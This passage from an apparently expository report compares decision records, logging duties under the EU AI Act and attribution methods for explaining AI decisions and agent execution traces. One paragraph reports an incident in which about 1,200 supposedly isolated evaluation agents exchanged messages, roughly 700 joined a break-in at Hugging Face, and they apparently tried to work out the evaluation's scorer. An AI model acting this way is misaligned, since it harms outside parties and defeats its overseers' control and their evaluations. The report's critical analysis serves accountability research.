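Software can check only some of this. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented records and put one defect in each version. The basic check, which tests whether a record has the required structure, rejected all 51 versions with a missing section but none of the other 113, which had empty fields or contradictions. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were empty. Three further checks detected the remaining defects, which is to be expected because Brandes designed both the checks and the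 defects.

Two records that passed every check are more informative. In one, Brandes changed a split vote among a dataset's labellers to a unanimous one. A reviewer could discover this only by comparing the record with a log that the decision-maker did not write. The other record is truthful, but the decision is wrong because the system applied a rule to a case that did not meet the rule's conditions. A careful reader can find this error by checking the rule against the listed evidence. The loan record is similar because it contains both the 90-day limit and the date of the old file.

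Brandes also examined 25 statements from a public EU database in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and under a stricter reading this was true of 24. The exact counts are uncertain because a language model graded the statements, although Brandes checked the grades. A mandatory field does not guarantee an answer, since one platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts.

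Record-keeping can also change how people behave. Brandes describes a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and others. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation called the change positive, but some reported that colleagues adjusted or falsified records. In one account, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

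According to Zhang's summary of the EU's AI Act, Article 12 requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically, Article 14 requires that people can oversee and interrupt them, and Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months.

Zhang's February 2026 paper gives 2 August 2026 as the date these duties become enforceable. The Digital Omnibus has since postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for some other high-risk systems (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

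If a lender deleted its logs at the six-month minimum, an applicant who complained about a loan decision after a year would find no record of it, unless another law required the lender to keep one. Zhang also points out that Article 12 seems to be written for cases where a provider controls the log. Someone who runs an AI agent at home may have no such provider.

### Records of what AI agents do

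An AI agent can take hundreds of actions for one request, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. The record of those actions therefore has to connect each one to the permission that allowed it. In the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include traceable identity, auditability and human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They note that the evidence and tools behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

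Public descriptions of agent systems cover logging much better than they cover control. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 46 research papers and 17 other documents, and counted how many clearly described each of six functions:

| Function | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Control over which tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Traces of what it did | 37 |
| Points at which someone can stop it | 6 |
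| Independent checks of the result | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with detailed technical information, so the sample is not representative. A system may also have controls that its public documents don't mention. Their main argument does not depend on the counts. People can use a log as evidence to hold an organisation to account, but a log doesn't stop an action, repair the damage or give anyone the right to complain. An agent's owner can use a good log to restore an edited file, but not to unsend a message. A person affected by the action may not know that a log exists.

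Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want records that also support the division of responsibility among the companies behind an agent. They define the causal contribution of party p to a harm ω in a run τ as

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr(ω | τ) − Pr(ω | τ without p's decisions)

A party is responsible if its contribution is positive and it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The records must therefore show what each party knew or should have known, as well as what its software did.

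This formula has the same weakness as occlusion. Suppose two add-ons from different companies each leak the same file, and either leak alone would have caused the harm. Removing one company's add-on leaves the probability of harm at 1, so both companies get a contribution of 0. The definitions then assign all responsibility to institutions such as standards bodies. Hu and colleagues describe κ as a theoretical guide that one can only estimate, for example by replaying a run with one component changed. A log can supply material for such a replay, but it doesn't contain the second probability, which concerns a run that never happened.

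An incident in July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from agents' records. Agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

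Investigators can count messages and participants if the records survive, but even 70,000 messages alone can't show that there were no others. METR was more tentative about motive, finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Investigators have to infer motive from what agents wrote and did, and a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

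### What records leave out

An approval in a log shows that someone with the right account accepted the action, but not that this person read the file. Shi and DiFranzo argue that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and habitual consent, though they did not measure this. They recommend asking for approval before actions that are serious or hard to reverse. Zhang's program can hold selected actions until a person approves them, and it deducts each of the agent's requests from a limited budget to discourage repeated attempts. These measures may leave people more time for each decision, but the log entry looks the same whether or not they use it. An approval after 12 seconds is a reason to ask officer 27 what she checked, though even ten minutes would not prove that she checked anything.

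Detailed records also create privacy risks. The loan record contains an applicant's job and savings, and the full log of an agent's work could contain private messages. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could expose vulnerable people or attract surveillance. They recommend recording only what reviewers are likely to need, restricting access and logging who looks at the records. But a reviewer may later need a detail that the bank left out or deleted.

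Often a decision can be repeated only in part. The bank can rerun loan model 3 if it has kept that version and the exact inputs. But a language model may pick its words at random, and an outside provider may have changed or withdrawn it since the decision. A program can't reproduce an officer's judgement. Brandes accepts a clear statement of these limits in place of a full repetition. Such a statement at least keeps readers from mistaking a judgement for a calculation.

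Even a complete and accurate record doesn't explain why the model produced this output. The loan record contains a job, savings and a score of 1, but not how much either input mattered. To find out whether the outdated file affected the result, someone has to run the model again with savings set to 0. As the occlusion example showed, the score stays at 1, so the applicant would have received the loan anyway. For an applicant without a job, the score would have been 1 with the savings and 0 without them, so the same outdated file would have changed the result. Both applicants' records would show the same breach of policy.

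## Attributions and decision records compared

A bank could explain a loan decision with either an attribution or a decision record, although the two share almost no content. In the earlier example, the applicant had a job and savings, and a score of 1 led the program to recommend a loan.

### Five questions about one loan

| Question | Attribution | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs moved the score? | Job 1/2, savings 1/2 (Shapley values, compared with an applicant who has neither) | Lists both inputs, without weights |
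| What would change the score? | No reliable answer | No answer, but it holds the inputs and model version needed to find one |
| Were the inputs correct? | No answer | The savings figure was 257 days old |
| Was the program permitted to act? | No answer | It could recommend loans, but policy ruled out account data older than 90 days |
| Who approved? | No answer | Officer 27, after 12 seconds |

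A decision record lists everything the model received, including inputs it ignored, which would have a Shapley value of 0. The attribution is also ambiguous because it depends on the method used, and Integrated Gradients would give (1/3, 2/3) for the same decision.

Losing either the job or the savings leaves the score unchanged, while losing both brings it down to 0. The two Shapley values of 1/2 suggest instead that losing either one would halve the score. Occlusion's values of (0, 0) correctly show that neither loss alone changes the score, but they don't show the effect of losing both. To find out what would change the score, someone has to run the model on other inputs. Four runs cover every case for the loan model, but with many features a bank would test only the changes that matter to the applicant.

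SHAP does not check whether the savings figure is correct. The record contains a reason to doubt it, but only a current bank statement could show whether the savings still existed.

The attribution would be the same if the bank had withdrawn the program's authority the day before, because permission is not part of the function that the model computes. The record also separates two things that are easy to confuse: the program stayed within its permission to recommend loans, but it broke the policy on old data.

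The officer approved the loan after the model had produced its output, so no attribution of that output can include her.

The decision record does better in this table partly because three of the five questions are about things outside the model. A bank that wanted to know whether its model had learned a spurious feature would learn little from a single record. It would learn more by computing attributions, or by changing the suspected feature and checking how the output responds.

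### An experiment with two classifiers and an agent

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the two kinds of explanation by experiment. They argue that attributions suit single predictions, but that explaining an AI agent requires its execution trace, which is the logged sequence of its actions, tool calls and observations in one run.

The paper first tests two classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and other work, measuring how similar the attribution rankings of words stayed when the inputs changed slightly. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small convolutional network. The abstract reports only the higher figure as evidence that attributions are stable. Even a correlation of 0.86 shows only that the attributions are consistent, since a stable attribution can still be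 wrong.

The agent, which ran on OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini, attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks, such as rebooking or cancelling a flight. GPT-5 then read each trace, without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and marked violations of six rules. The table gives the shares of failed and successful runs marked as violating each rule.

| Violation | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
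| Lost track of the state of the task | 53% | 19% |
| Acted against the user's goal | 63% | 42% |
| Departed from its plan | 21% | 13% |
| Did not notice or repair an error | 68% | 68% |
| Chose the wrong tool | 26% | 29% |
| Used a tool incorrectly | 32% | 45% |

The state-tracking rule stands out. An agent violates it if, for example, it keeps working with a booking that it has already changed. Runs flagged for this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without the flag. Chaduvula and colleagues write that the violation reduces the probability of success by 49%, which is the relative size of this 36-point gap. The word "reduces" is too strong because it implies causation, and a difficult task could both confuse the agent and make it fail.

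The sample is also small, since only 16 runs had the state-tracking mark. If the mark were unrelated to success, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. With six independent marks, at least one would show such a difference by chance about 15% of the time.

The paper's published counts are also inconsistent. All the percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but another table gives 28 and 22. If three of the 31 successes were really failures, the gap between runs with and without the mark could be anywhere from 27 to 55 points, depending on which three.

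The result did not recur on a second set of 33 web tasks, where an agent running on GPT-4.1 succeeded only twice. State-tracking violations appeared in 45% of the failures and in one of the two successes. The paper treats choosing the wrong tool as a decisive mistake on these tasks because it was marked in 15 of the 31 failures and in neither success. But even if these marks were unrelated to success, there would be a 29% chance that neither successful run had one.

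Chaduvula and colleagues brought SHAP into the comparison by training a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from the six marks, then computing SHAP values for that model. Acting against the user's goal had the highest average value (0.47), followed by state tracking and incorrect tool use (both 0.42). They conclude that SHAP can summarise what matters across many runs, but that attributions cannot reliably diagnose what went wrong in a single run. The project page for *From Features to Actions* makes the stronger claim that attributions "fail to diagnose" such failures.

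The experiment doesn't support either version. SHAP explained a small model of the marks, not the agent's own model. Each mark applies to a whole run, so no method that received only the six marks could have found the step where the run went wrong. The paper also doesn't test whether GPT-5 found the right step, because it compares the marks only with success or failure. Two of the six marks were more common in successful runs.

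The reasoning behind the conclusion is stronger than the experiment. Attribution scores for an agent's final message can't reveal a mistake made 20 steps earlier if those steps are not among the features, but a researcher could include them.

### Attributions computed over an agent's log

*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) treats each action as the output of a model whose input is the history so far:

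action at step t = π(everything observed and done up to step t)

It divides that history into components, each containing one observation or one action. Each log entry then becomes a feature that an attribution method can score.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, tested this on 1,349 runs in which a language model, with further checks, had labelled one entry as the main cause of an action. One of their methods is occlusion applied to the log. It removes an entry and measures how much less likely the recorded action becomes:

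score(entry) = average log p(token | full log) − average log p(token | log without the entry)

where the average runs over the tokens of the action. The labelled cause ranked first in 53.7% of cases. By the paper's own breakdown, this comes to 92% when the cause was the entry immediately before the action, and 30% when it was further back. A rule that always blamed the last entry would have been right 38% of the time. Their other method, which adds the entries one at a time in order, was right 36.9% of the time, so it did no better than that rule.

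One possible reason for the drop is repetition. If an agent reads an account number and then writes it into its plan, removing the original entry barely affects the next action, because the plan still contains the number. Removing only the loan applicant's job changed nothing for a similar reason.

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, point out that one action can have several explanations. An airline agent may cancel a booking because of a policy, but take the booking number from the customer's message. Their method therefore starts from an auditor's question:

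1. Write an alternative to the recorded action that leaves out the aspect in question, such as proceeding without a particular booking number.
2. Give a small open model the log and both actions, and measure how strongly it prefers the recorded one.
3. Compute the gradient of this preference for every token in the log.
4. Multiply the size of each gradient by exp(R/τ), where R is the token's similarity to the question and τ is a setting, and combine the results for each entry.

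Three small models do this separately. If their top entries differ, another small model selects from their leading candidates. The table shows how often the method found the labelled source for 1,041 questions about agents running on GPT-4.1. It also shows the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues tested on the whole log.

| Question | Gradient-based method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
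|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed this action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to this action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The questions about policies and values resemble the loan questions about permission and inputs. Gradients helped find the relevant policy but did poorly at finding where values came from. In one case, an agent took a postcode from a customer's order history and used it twice. The method picked the step where the agent reused the postcode instead of the tool response that first supplied it. In 73% of its errors on this kind of question, the method picked a later mention of the same information. Logging the source of each value when the system uses it would make this guesswork unnecessary.

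At least one human reviewer questioned the labelled source in 17.6% of all cases, usually because another entry was also plausible.

These scores also don't describe what the agent's own model computed, because the gradients come from other models. In a separate test, some of the small models that were worse at predicting the agent's actions were better at finding the labelled sources. The method seems to find entries that fit the question, whether or not the agent relied on them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish causes inside the acting model.

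They also ran a test much closer to what Chaduvula and colleagues wanted to know. On a collection of failed runs called Who&When, the gradient-based method identified the exact step that caused the failure in 23.8% of computer-generated cases and 15.5% of hand-crafted ones. The best results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that read the logs directly, were 16.6% and 8.8%. Random guessing would achieve 19.1% and 4.2%. Attributions found some of the failures but missed most of them, and they beat guessing by less than five percentage points on the computer-generated cases. Newer models may read logs better than GPT-4o did.

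### Explanations written from execution traces

A trace can run to hundreds of entries, which few users would read. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn it into a structured report and then into a short text. A language model first divides the user's goal into separate requirements. At every step, the program records three things about each requirement:

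- whether the agent's next action treats it as settled;
- whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs support it;
- whether anything returned by a tool supports it.

The program accepts a "yes" only with a pointer to a specific log entry. Fixed rules then turn each of the eight possible combinations into a label. If the agent treats a requirement as settled and neither kind of evidence supports it, the label is "ungrounded". For the loan, a requirement could be to confirm the applicant's savings from data less than 90 days old. The recommendation treats this as settled, but the log contains only the old file, so the requirement would be labeled "ungrounded".

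Vineis and colleagues processed 548 traces of agents answering questions with tools. For 32 of them, a person filled in the same kind of report by hand. The measure of fidelity is

fidelity = requirements reported correctly at each step / all requirements in the human's report

with both counts added up over the steps. Any discrepancy counts as an error, including a pointer to the wrong evidence. The table compares reports built in stages with reports that the same language model wrote in one go.

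| Agent | Traces checked | Built in stages | Written in one go |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates reasoning and tool use) | 12 | 0.904 | 0.075 |
| Plan-and-act (plans, acts, then reviews) | 12 | 0.842 | 0.057 |
| TRAIL (published traces of another agent) | 8 | 0.644 | 0.046 |

Fidelity may be lower for TRAIL because its logs mostly contain the agent's reasoning and lack explicit calls to outside tools. There were also only eight TRAIL traces, and their scores varied widely.

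The scores for reports written in one go make the alternative to staged reports look worse than it is. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, had to fill in the tested method's complicated form for a whole trace at once. When it wrote an ordinary summary instead, human raters judged 46% of the summaries unfaithful to the trace, which is poor but far from total failure. They gave a favourable overall rating to 31% of these summaries and to 97% of the texts based on the staged reports. The model also produced no summary for 18% of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, mainly because some traces were too long for it.

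These results are good evidence that a summary of a log is more accurate if software first ties each claim to an entry. They don't show that such a summary is better than an attribution. Vineis and colleagues describe older explanation methods as inadequate for agents, but they compared their method only with a language model's reports and summaries. Their explanations also cover what the agent did and wrote, and written reasoning can leave out what influenced the agent.

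None of these studies measured whether people perform a task better with records or with attributions. The raters in the study by Vineis and colleagues judged the texts but made no decisions with them. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Chaduvula co-wrote, leaves controlled user studies to future work. A fair experiment would include both kinds of fault, such as outdated savings figures in some loan files and a model's reliance on a spurious feature in others. Participants would get an attribution, a record, both or neither, and the researchers would count how many faults of each kind each group found.

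### Recomputing and testing an attribution

A record that keeps the exact inputs and the model version lets an auditor recompute an attribution months after the decision. Without the version, the auditor might explain a retrained model that did not produce the decision.

The record also has to include the method and its settings. Because Shapley values change with the baseline, an auditor who doesn't know which baseline the bank used can't tell whether the bank made a mistake. If the baseline is a group of past applicants, the bank needs to keep a fixed copy of that group's data. For methods that draw random samples, it should also log the number of samples and the seed.

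Chaduvula and colleagues propose storing such material together in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains the explanation, the evidence and context behind it, and the results of reliability checks. For the loan, these could be the Shapley values, the decision record and the result of a replay. Raza and colleagues' survey proposes a similar packet for agents, but neither publication tests whether auditors find more errors with one.

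A replay with one logged input changed goes as follows:

1. Load the logged model version and inputs.
2. Run the model and check that it reproduces the logged output.
3. Change one input, leave the others alone and run it again.
4. Compare the change in output with what the attribution suggested.

If the output in step 2 differs from the logged one, the record is incomplete or wrong, and any attribution computed from it may explain a different decision. In the loan example, setting savings to 0 leaves the score at 1, although savings had a Shapley value of 1/2. For an applicant without a job, savings has a Shapley value of 1, which the replay confirms.

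Replay can also show which decisions a known data error affected. Suppose the bank finds that 1,000 approved loans used outdated savings figures, and 700 of the borrowers had jobs. Setting savings to 0 changes the score for only the other 300, so the bank can check their current savings first. Attributions can help when an auditor has hundreds of logged inputs and no reason to suspect any of them. Checking the sources of the inputs with the highest attributions is a sensible start, though an input with a low attribution can still matter in combination with others.

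Agents are harder to replay because the same log can lead to different actions. An investigator has to repeat the run and compare probabilities:

effect = P(action | original log) − P(action | log with one entry changed)

If the agent takes the action in 18 of 20 replays with the original log and in 8 of 20 with the changed one, the estimated effect is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.25 to 0.75.

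The investigator also has to decide what to do with the entries after the changed one. Keeping them fixed, as Chen and colleagues do when they remove an entry, takes little compute but can hide an influence that passed through them. Letting the agent continue from the changed entry captures that influence, but the agent may then make a tool call that isn't in the log, and the investigator would have to simulate the response. The result would then depend partly on how realistic the simulation is.
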